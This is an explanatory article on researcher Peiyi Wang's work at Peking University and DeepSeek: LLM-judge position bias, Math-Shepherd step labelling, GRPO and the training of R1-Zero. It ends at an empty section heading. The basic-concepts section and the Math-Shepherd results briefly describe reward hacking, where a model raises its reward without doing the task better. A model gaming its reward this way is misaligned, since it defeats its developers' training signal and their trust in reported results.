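# Peiyi Wang: from language research at Peking University to DeepSeek's reasoning models

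## Career from Peking University to DeepSeek

Peiyi Wang researches natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wang is best known for work on Math-Shepherd and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Wang is the first author of the December 2023 paper on Math-Shepherd, a method for scoring the steps of a mathematical solution without human labels. DeepSeek credits Wang and a colleague, Daya Guo, equally with creating DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to write out long reasoning through training that rewarded correct final answers.

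### Basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write solutions. Developers usually train it further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on R1-Zero and its successor R1, that people who write example answers often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that imitates the answers cannot learn those habits.

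The reward can come from a reward model, a model trained to score another model's answers. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each final answer with the known one, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is then labelled correct. A process reward model scores each step, so it can locate an error. Its training needs a label for every step, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the human labour of producing these labels as the main obstacle to using such models.

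Developers can also use a rule-based reward instead of a reward model. A fixed check computes this reward, for example by testing whether the final answer matches the correct one or whether a program passes its tests. The choice matters because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. A reward model makes mistakes, and long training gives the model being trained many chances to find and exploit them.

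Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most common one. Most experiments in Wang's work on mathematics use GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and MATH, a set of competition-level problems. Both were standard tests in 2023 and 2024 but are now easy for models. R1 solved 97.3% of a 500-problem sample of MATH.

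Reinforcement learning also needs an algorithm that turns rewards into adjustments to the model. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard choice, trains a second network to estimate the model's expected reward and favours outputs that earn more than the estimate. The second network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes extra memory and computing time. Its estimates are also hard to get right when the only reward comes at the end of an answer.

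GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) replaces the second network with a comparison among several answers the model writes to the same question. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

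### First papers at Peking University

The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists 25 papers from 2022 to 2025 under the name Peiyi Wang. One entry gives the name in Chinese, 王培懿. The seven papers from 2022 deal with older problems in the field, mostly extracting structured information from text or sorting texts into categories. None is about mathematics. Wang is first author of three of the seven.

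One of the three concerns few-shot sequence labelling, in which a system marks names or other items in text after seeing only a few labelled examples. Earlier methods compared the text with the examples word by word, which could split a name of several words. Wang, Runxin Xu, Tianyu Liu and colleagues compared whole stretches of text instead. Their method builds a representation of each candidate stretch, matches it against a prototype for each type of item and then resolves conflicts between candidates. It gave the best results at the time on the FewNERD and SNIPS test sets.

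Another paper deals with continual relation extraction, in which a model must recognise relations between things mentioned in a text, such as a person and a birthplace, while new kinds of relation keep being added. Models tend to get worse at the old relations as they learn the new ones. Wang and the co-authors argued that the model had often not learned the old relations well enough to begin with, whereas most researchers had blamed the later training for corrupting what it knew. The model had learned just enough to distinguish each relation from the others it had seen, so it failed when a similar one appeared later. They made the early training harder by adding adversarial classes, which improved the best existing systems on two benchmarks.

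Wang also worked on classifying text into categories that form a tree, with broad labels above narrow ones. Zihan Wang led this work, and Peiyi Wang was second author. Existing systems processed the text and the tree separately, then combined the results. The new method used the tree during training to build matched pairs of texts, so the text encoder learned the structure and didn't need the tree afterwards. Peiyi Wang's third first-author paper of 2022 is about parsing sentences into graphs of their meaning. The parser learned simple structures before complex ones.

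Zhifang Sui of Peking University co-authored 17 of the 25 papers and is usually listed last or second to last, where computer scientists tend to put the senior researcher. *Math-Shepherd* lists Wang and Sui in the same laboratory, the National Key Laboratory for Multimedia Information Processing, which fits the description of Wang as a member of Sui's group. Tianyu Liu co-authored 12 of the papers, Liang Chen six and Lei Li four.

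In 2023, Wang's papers began to shift towards large language models. Wang was third author of a paper on which examples in a prompt deserve the most weight, and of another on speeding up text generation by having a fast network draft several words that the main model then checks together. Wang's four papers with Lei Li all appear in 2024 proceedings, including Math-Shepherd and a study of whether AI models judge other models' answers fairly. The Anthology dates papers by conference, which can be much later than the work itself. Math-Shepherd, for example, had been public since December 2023.

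### The move to DeepSeek

*Math-Shepherd* lists Peking University as Wang's only affiliation, with a footnote that Wang contributed during an internship at DeepSeek. Two months later, in February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the report on a mathematics model, listed Wang under both DeepSeek and Peking University, again with an internship note. In January 2025, Wang wrote of having joined DeepSeek "last year", which would be 2024.

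The simplest reading of this evidence is that Wang was an intern in 2023, perhaps into early 2024, and took a regular post later in 2024. The month is uncertain because the note in *DeepSeekMath* describes Wang's status during the work, which could have changed by the time the paper came out. Wang may also have used "joined" loosely to refer to some part of the internship.

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 report on a model for programming, lists all three interns from *DeepSeekMath* but marks nobody as an intern. This only weakly suggests that they had regular posts by that summer, because the report gives no individual affiliations. The first clear evidence that Wang had a regular post dates from April 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for general questions, gives DeepSeek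 as Wang's sole affiliation. It marks Zijun Liu, the other equal first contributor, as an intern, but not Wang.

None of these papers gives a degree or a graduation date for Wang.

Wang was one of three interns on *DeepSeekMath*, along with Qihao Zhu, also of Peking University, and Zhihong Shao of Tsinghua University. All three were core contributors to that paper and later to R1, so DeepSeek had given interns central work before hiring them. The R1 author list marks another intern, Zijun Liu, as no longer with the team. Wang also knew Runxin Xu, a co-author on three of the 2022 papers, whom *Math-Shepherd* already listed with a DeepSeek affiliation. There is no record of whether Xu had anything to do with Wang's internship.

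### Ranks in DeepSeek's author lists

DeepSeek's smaller papers list the main contributors first, while its reports on large general models group contributors by role and list them alphabetically by first name. The report on DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which R1-Zero and R1 build, lists Wang under research and engineering; the other groups are data annotation, and business and compliance. It does not designate anyone, including Wang, as a core contributor. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) and the report on DeepSeek-V4 (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) also list Wang under research and engineering.

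| Report | Date | Wang's place |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd* | December 2023 | First author; internship |
| Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | Second of 11 authors; one of four core contributors; internship |
| Zhu and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | Fifth author, without the asterisk that the first four names carry |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Research and engineering; no ranks |
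| Guo and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025, revised January 2026 | One of 18 core contributors |
| Liu and colleagues, on reward models | April 2025 | Second author; equal contribution with the first |
| Liu and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Research and engineering |
| Xu and colleagues, on DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Research and engineering; no mark of departure |

The *Peiyi Wang* entry in LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers, also lists two earlier reports, DeepSeek LLM and DeepSeek-V2. The table omits them because LLMpeople gives only their titles and states that the entry is based on one public source and no official ones.

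Bylines are good evidence of where someone worked and roughly when, though they do not prove employment, since Zijun Liu is listed as a contributor to R1 and was an intern. Marks for core or equal contribution give some idea of standing within a paper, but bylines are poor evidence of how much a person did. Wang's place among the more than 200 names in the V4 list reflects alphabetical order by first name. The people who counted the names on 27 DeepSeek papers in May 2026 also warned that signatures do not measure contribution. R1 is the exception among the large reports, because Guo and colleagues include a paragraph on what each core contributor did. That paragraph is the team's own account, but it is far more informative than a rank, and it is the source of the equal credit for R1-Zero.

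People with the same name can also be mixed up. The V4 list has two consecutive entries for "Yao Li", which may be two people or a mistake. The evidence that the Peking University author and the DeepSeek researcher are the same Peiyi Wang is fairly strong. The same personal e-mail address appears in *Math-Shepherd* in 2023 and in the study of reward models in 2025. A matching handle on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, belongs to the account that hosts the Math-Shepherd dataset. There is no similar evidence for the GitHub account that LLMpeople attributes to Wang. The directory calls the account verified but does not explain how, so it is safer to leave the account, and anything published there, out of Wang's record.

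The V4 report is the latest evidence of Wang's present position. It lists all 18 core contributors to R1 and marks the names of people who have left with an asterisk. Two of the 18, Haowei Zhang and Daya Guo, have asterisks that they did not have in the V3.2 list of December 2025. Wang's name has none, so Wang was still at DeepSeek when the company drew up the list in 2026.

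## Experiments on AI judges and on scoring reasoning steps

In early 2023, researchers began using GPT-4 to mark the answers of other language models, because human marking is slow and expensive. With one popular prompt, GPT-4 received a question and two answers and scored each answer from 1 to 10. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the result depended on which answer came first.

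They ran the prompt, which told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, on 80 questions, then swapped the two answers and ran it again. A fair judge should prefer the same answer both times. When the answers came from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions (46.3%) and ChatGPT, as judge, on 66 (82.5%). GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

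The order of the answers mattered most when they were close in quality, which is also when a judge is most useful. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, it changed its verdict on only 4 of 80 questions.

The authors proposed three corrections. First, they changed the prompt to ask for the explanation before the scores instead of after, so that the explanation could influence the scores, and they averaged the scores from several runs. Second, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Third, they had people judge the fifth of the questions with the most divided verdicts.

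To measure the gains, three authors marked all 80 pairs and took the majority view as the standard. The two automatic corrections together raised GPT-4's agreement with that standard from 52.7% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 58.7%. Most of GPT-4's gain came from having it explain its judgment before scoring and averaging the scores over several runs. Six runs without the swap reached 60.9%, so splitting the six runs between both orders added little more than one question in 80.

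With human help, GPT-4's score rose to 73.8% and ChatGPT's to 71.3%, about the same as a single human marker's (71.7%). Part of this gain is automatic, because the human marks seem to come from the same majority vote used as the standard. Correcting a random fifth of GPT-4's verdicts would have raised its score to about 70%, so choosing the disputed questions instead added about four points.

Newer judges are steadier, but many still favour answers in one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. The least biased, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split its verdicts almost evenly between the two positions, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4, then a month old, favoured one about 58% of the time. The median judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 9% of the questions in one benchmark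 and 17% in a harder one. The researchers switched off the reasoning that some models write before answering, which might have changed the results. Position bias also varies with the task. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, judges changed more than 30% of their verdicts on English-to-Chinese translations when the order changed.

### A narrow meaning of alignment

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, studied how a model scores its own solutions. The paper uses "alignment" to mean making a model assign higher probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones, rather than the usual sense of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. After ordinary fine-tuning, models ranked a correct solution above a wrong one only about 70% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding a term to the training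 objective raised average accuracy on three test sets by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Training on more of the model's own correct solutions did nearly as well, with gains of 1.5 to 2.3 points. Both methods used only the final answer to decide whether a solution was correct.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

*Math-Shepherd*, the paper from Wang's internship at DeepSeek, applied the same check to individual steps. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method game-playing programs can use to judge a position by playing out many continuations and counting the wins.

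Suppose a problem has a known answer a*, and a model has written a solution in several steps. To label step i, the method keeps the solution up to and including that step and discards the rest. Another model, called the completer, then finishes the solution N times, which gives N final answers a₁, …, a_N. The step can get either of two labels:

- Hard label: 1 if at least one of the N answers equals a*, and 0 otherwise.
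- Soft label: the number of answers equal to a*, divided by N.

If 3 of 8 completions from a step reach the known answer, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 3/8. If none of the 8 completions from the next step reaches the answer, both labels for that step are 0, and the solution probably went wrong there.

A mistaken step can still get a hard label of 1 if the completer recovers from it. If each of N completions recovers with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. In the authors' data, hard labels became less accurate beyond four completions because more mistaken steps were labelled 1, while soft labels kept getting closer to human judgements as N grew. Reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, so the authors used hard labels, which were simpler to train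 on.

The reward model learns to predict these labels. It gives each step a score r between 0 and 1, and training reduces the sum over all steps of −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where y is the label. This loss penalises confident errors heavily. The trained model can score new solutions without the completer or the known answer.

To compare whole solutions, Math-Shepherd gives each one the score of its weakest step, following earlier work at OpenAI, because one wrong step can ruin a solution and an average would hide it. In one solution to a problem from a Hungarian school exam, the sum of six terms of a sequence was given as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. An outcome reward model scored this solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a solution with the right answer. Math-Shepherd gave the faulty step 0.53 and later steps 0.38, while the lowest score shown for the solution with the right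 answer was 0.85.

The authors checked the labels by marking 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. The hard labels matched the hand marks 86% of the time, compared with about 75% for two older automatic methods. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 91%. The checked labels came from a 70-billion-parameter completer writing four completions per step, whereas the labels used for training came from a 7-billion-parameter completer writing eight. The training labels may therefore have been less accurate, especially on the harder MATH problems, which the check did not cover.

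### Choosing answers and training models

The training data consisted of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with a label for every step. Producing the labels takes a lot of computing. If the average solution had five steps, the completer would have had to write more than 17 million completions. The authors list the computing cost as a limitation, though they put it well below the cost of human labels.

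In the main test, a model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and different methods chose the final answer. The table gives the percentage correct on 500 MATH problems for three models. In the combined methods, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score.

| Method of choosing | LLaMA2-70B | LLemma-34B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 39.4 | 44.2 | 45.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 40.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
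| Outcome reward model plus voting | 42.0 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| Math-Shepherd plus voting | 45.2 | 47.3 | 48.1 |

Math-Shepherd beat the outcome reward model with all three models, but for the strongest, DeepSeek-67B, the margin was small: 1.7 points without voting and 1.1 with it, or between five and nine problems out of 500. An outcome reward model with voting did as well as Math-Shepherd without it. Math-Shepherd's lead with all three models is better evidence of an advantage than any single margin.

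Math-Shepherd also did better in this test than a reward model trained on PRM800K, a set of step labels that OpenAI collected from people. But its dataset was four times as large, and its solutions resembled those being tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. The result therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate.

The authors then used the step scores for reinforcement learning with PPO, giving a reward after every step instead of only at the end of the answer. DeepSeekMath later applied this idea to GRPO. Mistral-7B, answering each problem once, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward only at the end, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about three-fifths of the improvement on each test.

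Before this training, Math-Shepherd was better than majority voting at choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems, with 37.3% accuracy against 35.1%. After it, Math-Shepherd was worse, with 41.1% against 42.3%. The authors think the original reward model was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved model. Their other experiments support this, since a small reward model also did worse than voting when it chose among a larger model's solutions. Reward hacking could have contributed too, because a reward model of this kind had also supplied the rewards in training. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

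The same problem appeared with newer models. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the Math-Shepherd data and used it to choose among 64 solutions to each of the same 500 problems. With solutions from Mistral-7B, the reward model got 47.2% of the problems right, compared with 36.2% for majority voting. With solutions from two stronger models, it did slightly worse than majority voting, scoring 54.4% against 55.6% and 82.0% against 84.0%. The researchers attribute this to the training solutions having come from older models, whose solutions look different from those of newer ones.

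### Potential and correctness

Labelling a reasoning step by its chance of leading to the right answer can misjudge whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label if a good completer recovers from the mistake, and a correct step in a hard problem can get a bad label if a weak completer fails to finish from it. This is the main criticism made by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had first tried Wang's method themselves. They argue that such labels train a model to predict future success, while a process reward model should check the current step.

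They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and tested each version on two tasks. On ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either accuracy is low. In the other task, the model had to choose the best of eight solutions, and they averaged its results over seven test sets.

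| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding errors | Choosing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen team's own completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, although it had fewer labels to learn from. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data was too lenient. On MATH problems, it passed 96.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 18.9% of the flawed ones. One of the main reasons for scoring steps was to catch solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, and the model did even worse on these. It located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

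The results for choosing answers were much closer, and the order was different. The Qwen team's own completion labels came first and human labels third. None of the four versions matched majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also object to using the weakest step's score. If each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last one already reflects the whole solution, and an earlier low score may only mean that the problem looked difficult at that point. In their tests, the last score worked better for models trained on completions, while the weakest step's score or the product of all the scores worked better for models trained on human or AI judgements. The argument for using the weakest step therefore holds for scores that measure correctness, but is much less convincing for the kind Wang's method produces.

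The objection is strong if the aim is to find mistakes, but Wang's definition is easier to defend if the aim is to get right answers, because it measures progress towards them directly. A check of correctness alone would pass a true step that leads nowhere. The Qwen team also tested stricter rules that required more of the eight completions to succeed, and the original rule, which requires only one success, worked best. Their final reward model still used completion labels, but kept only the solutions where an AI judge agreed with those labels about where the error was. It scored 73.5 for finding errors and 67.6 for choosing answers, ahead of majority voting.

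Other groups also found that the two kinds of score work well together. Wu and colleagues measured much the same gap in finding errors, with a model trained on Math-Shepherd data scoring 25.3 and one trained on PRM800K scoring 57.5. In choosing answers, however, the two models tied on Mistral-7B's solutions, while the Math-Shepherd model did slightly better on a Qwen model's solutions (82.0% to 80.8%) and clearly worse on a DeepSeek model's (54.4% to 59.4%). Multiplying the two scores worked better than using either alone in all three cases and raised the result for finding errors to 63.0.

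In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined Math-Shepherd with formal proofs. Their system translated individual reasoning steps into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tried to prove them. Of the four existing reward models they tested, Math-Shepherd was best at choosing among five solutions to MATH problems, whichever of four models had written them. Adding the proof checks improved its results by 0.6 to 2.7 points.

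Models that correct their own work make it harder to define a good step. Wu and colleagues noticed that some solutions with right answers had low correctness scores, and suggest that a wrong step matters less when a model can recover from it. They think this is probably one reason DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1. Under Wang's definition, a mistake that the model can still correct may count as a good step. That is a flaw in a tool for checking proofs, but it may be an advantage if the tool only has to predict whether the final answer will be right.

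## One formula for several training methods in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that DeepSeek released in February 2024, and Wang is the second author of the paper on it. Shao and colleagues started from one of DeepSeek's programming models and trained it further, mostly on mathematical web pages, of which they had collected 120 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The resulting model solved 36.2% of MATH problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 46.8% and reinforcement learning to 51.7%, close to the 52.9% the paper lists for GPT-4. No open model had passed 50% before without tools or voting. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest gain, but the paper is now known mainly for introducing GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used. The paper also contains a formula that describes GRPO and several older training methods in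 the same terms.

### The formula

The formula describes the update that a training method makes to a model:

∇J = average over (q, o) of [ (1/|o|) × Σₜ GC(q, o, t) × ∇log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

Here q is a question, o is an answer and |o| is the answer's length in tokens. π is the probability the model assigns to token oₜ, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. ∇log π is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that probability fastest. GC, the gradient coefficient, is the weight on each token. A positive weight makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a weight of zero has no effect.

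Three choices define a method: the data source, which provides the answers; the reward function, which scores them; and the algorithm, which turns the score into a coefficient. Shao and colleagues call this a "unified paradigm" and fit six methods into it.

| Method | Source of the answers | Reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers chosen by people | None | Always 1 |
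| Rejection sampling | The model before this training | Check of the final answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it is now | Check of the final answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | Pairs of answers from the model before this training | Check of the final answer | Positive for the right answer, negative for the wrong one |
| PPO | The model as it is now | Reward model | Reward compared with a second network's estimate |
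| GRPO | Groups of answers from the model as it is now | Reward model | Reward compared with the group's, plus a small correction |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each question, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the correct ones. The online version differs only in replacing the stored answers with new ones from the model as it trains. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, and its coefficient is largest when the model favours the wrong one.

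*DeepSeekMath* has to simplify PPO and GRPO to fit them into the formula. Both algorithms limit how much a token's probability can usefully change while the model trains on one batch of answers. If the model makes only one update per batch, the limit never applies, so the paper leaves it out. The team trained the DeepSeekMath model this way. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team trained R1-Zero by splitting each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and updating the model after each part, so the formula only approximates that training.

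### Four answers under two methods

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rejection sampling uses these rewards as weights, so the model learns to imitate the right answer and learns nothing directly from the other three.

GRPO gives the right answer a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely. The weights are the same as when 4 of 16 answers are right, because a quarter of the answers are right in both cases.

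GRPO also gives more weight to rare successes. If a fraction p of the answers is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When one answer in four is right, it gets 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. When three in four are right, each gets 0.58 and the wrong answer gets −1.73. Rejection sampling would give every right answer a weight of 1 in both cases. DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a reward model and could take intermediate values, so its weights could take more than two values, but they were calculated the same way.

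The small correction in the table keeps the model close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. It equals β(π_ref/π − 1), where π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives the token. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04. If training has halved a token's probability, the correction adds 0.04 to the token's weight, which is small compared with 1.73. The R1 team later cut β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change much more. PPO usually subtracts a similar penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps the penalty separate, so it doesn't complicate the comparison between answers.

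Because of the division by |o|, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets the same total weight as one of 100 tokens, so each token in the longer answer is penalized only a tenth as much. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In the example, its weights would be 0.75 and −0.25. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that the variant worked well on a 7-billion-parameter model. The GRPO formula in the R1 paper also omits the division by length, though this may just be to simplify the notation.

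### Testing the parts

Shao and colleagues used the formula to plan experiments on a smaller version of the model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They tested this model on GSM8K and MATH and published the results as graphs.

The two kinds of rejection sampling give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the source of the answers. They did about equally well early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. DeepSeekMath explains that the model at first still resembles the one that generated the stored answers, but as it changes, those answers reflect its current mistakes less and less.

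GRPO then beat online rejection sampling. DeepSeekMath credits GRPO's varying positive and negative weights, but the comparison also changed a second part of the formula, the reward. Online rejection sampling used a fixed check of the final answer, whereas GRPO used a trained reward model, so either change could have helped. The experiments didn't compare GRPO with PPO, the algorithm it was meant to replace, so the case for replacing PPO rested on GRPO's lower use of memory and computing.

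Rewarding each step worked better than giving a single reward for the whole answer. DeepSeekMath built on Math-Shepherd to score every step, then normalised the scores across all the steps in the group. Each token's weight is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If an answer's three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1, their tokens get weights of 0, −0.5 and −1 respectively. The second step's weight is negative despite its positive score because it includes the last step's −1.

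In another experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeekMath addressed a problem Wang had met in Math-Shepherd, where the reward model seemed to fall behind the model it was training. The team retrained the reward model on the improved model's answers, mixed in 10% of the older data, and continued training. Two rounds of this improved the results significantly, with most of the gain in the first.

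The main training run used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The model also improved on two Chinese tests, from 84.6% to 88.8% on one and from 73.2% to 79.6% on the other, although this stage used only English questions.

DeepSeekMath also examines what reinforcement learning improved. Many answers were sampled for each question to measure how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one answer was right. Reinforcement learning raised the first figure but not the second. For example, a model might get a problem right in 20 of 64 attempts but give one particular wrong answer 25 times. Majority voting then fails, even though the model can solve the problem. If training raises the number of right answers to 40, majority voting succeeds, but the second figure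 stays the same because the model had already given at least one right answer.

Shao and colleagues concluded that training seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce, without improving its "fundamental capabilities". They thought their narrow choice of questions and simple sampling method might be part of the reason. After R1-Zero, researchers disputed whether the same holds for larger runs.

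### An independent derivation of the policy gradient

The core of the formula was already well known in reinforcement learning as the policy gradient. Suppose a model gives each possible answer o the probability π(o), and the answer earns a reward r(o). The average reward is

J = Σ π(o) r(o).

Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so ∇J = Σ r(o) ∇π(o). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this becomes

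∇J = Σ π(o) r(o) ∇log π(o).

This is the reward times ∇log π, averaged over the model's own answers. Writing log π(o) as a sum over tokens gives the formula in DeepSeekMath with the reward as the coefficient, except that DeepSeekMath also divides the sum by the answer's length. Ronald Williams published an algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, in 1992.

In posts on 28 January 2025, Wang described joining DeepSeek with no experience of reinforcement learning, deriving the formula independently, and only later learning that it was the policy gradient. Wang also credited the formula with sustaining confidence in the R1-Zero run, but was recalling this after R1's release, when the run had already succeeded.

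The derivation gives some reason for that confidence. It doesn't require example solutions or a reward for each step. If the final check is reliable and the model sometimes gets a question right, the update points towards a higher average reward. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that the model will learn long reasoning or that training will stay stable.

Rejection sampling and GRPO also look more alike when both are seen as policy gradient methods. Probabilities add up to 1, so making right answers more likely must make others less likely, even when wrong answers have a weight of zero. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, mainly makes each update less noisy, which is useful when training uses only a few answers to each question. Leaving aside the division by length, the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update.

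DeepSeekMath adds the comparison. The formula includes methods that aren't usually thought of as reinforcement learning, such as supervised fine-tuning, and shows which part to change in an experiment while keeping the others fixed. It also makes untried combinations easy to see. The paper's table pairs GRPO with a reward model, and the plans it describes for better rewards all involve better reward models. R1-Zero still used GRPO and fresh answers, but its reward came from fixed checks, as in rejection sampling.

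Later papers make similar comparisons. Lan's *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* relates newer algorithms through the policy gradient theorem, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) links three of them through the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The formula also shows that every method it covers relies entirely on the reward being correct, a weakness that Shao and colleagues discuss. If the one answer marked right in the earlier example were wrong, GRPO would still give it a weight of 1.73. Shao and colleagues note that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were reportedly wrong, even though trained people had produced them with care. They planned to look for algorithms that could cope with unreliable rewards. Wang has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance. The nearest texts under Wang's name are this discussion and the R1 team's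 collective statement on misuse.

### Credit for GRPO

According to the contribution statement in *DeepSeek-R1*, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, wrote the first implementation and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Wang and Runxin Xu then refined the algorithm. Zhibin Gou later proposed a much looser limit on how far token probabilities could move, and worked with Zhihong Shao and Song to show that it was important.

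The statement doesn't describe Wang and Xu's refinements. Several settings changed between DeepSeekMath and R1, including group size and the strength of the pull towards the reference model, but there is no basis for attributing any of them to Wang. The DeepSeekMath byline would have been a poor guide to credit because it lists Song fifth and marks Wang, but not Song, as a core contributor.

Colleagues' pages divide the credit for GRPO differently. In *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, Palomar (2025) says Song proposed it and mentions no one else. *Junxiao Song*, a profile on Palomar's website, adds little as evidence because it uses the same words, and according to a footnote, DeepSeek-R1 helped write it. Another DeepSeek researcher's page credits GRPO to the team that the researcher leads. These accounts can all be true, since one person can propose an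 algorithm that a team then develops, but none supports calling Wang GRPO's inventor.

GRPO has had a mixed record outside DeepSeek. In Logic-RL, one of the projects covered by *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, PPO was significantly more accurate, and GRPO came last of the three algorithms tested. Another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, chose ordinary PPO. Others got strong results with modified versions of GRPO. DAPO, for example, changed the limit on probability changes, how training questions are selected and how tokens are weighted. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V4 in 2026.

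## DeepSeek-V3 and the training of R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version trained only to predict text, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The choice of base model mattered a great deal because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that a model already gives occasionally. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models gave longer but repetitive answers and did not improve meaningfully on the team's main test. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

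### Wang's part in the work

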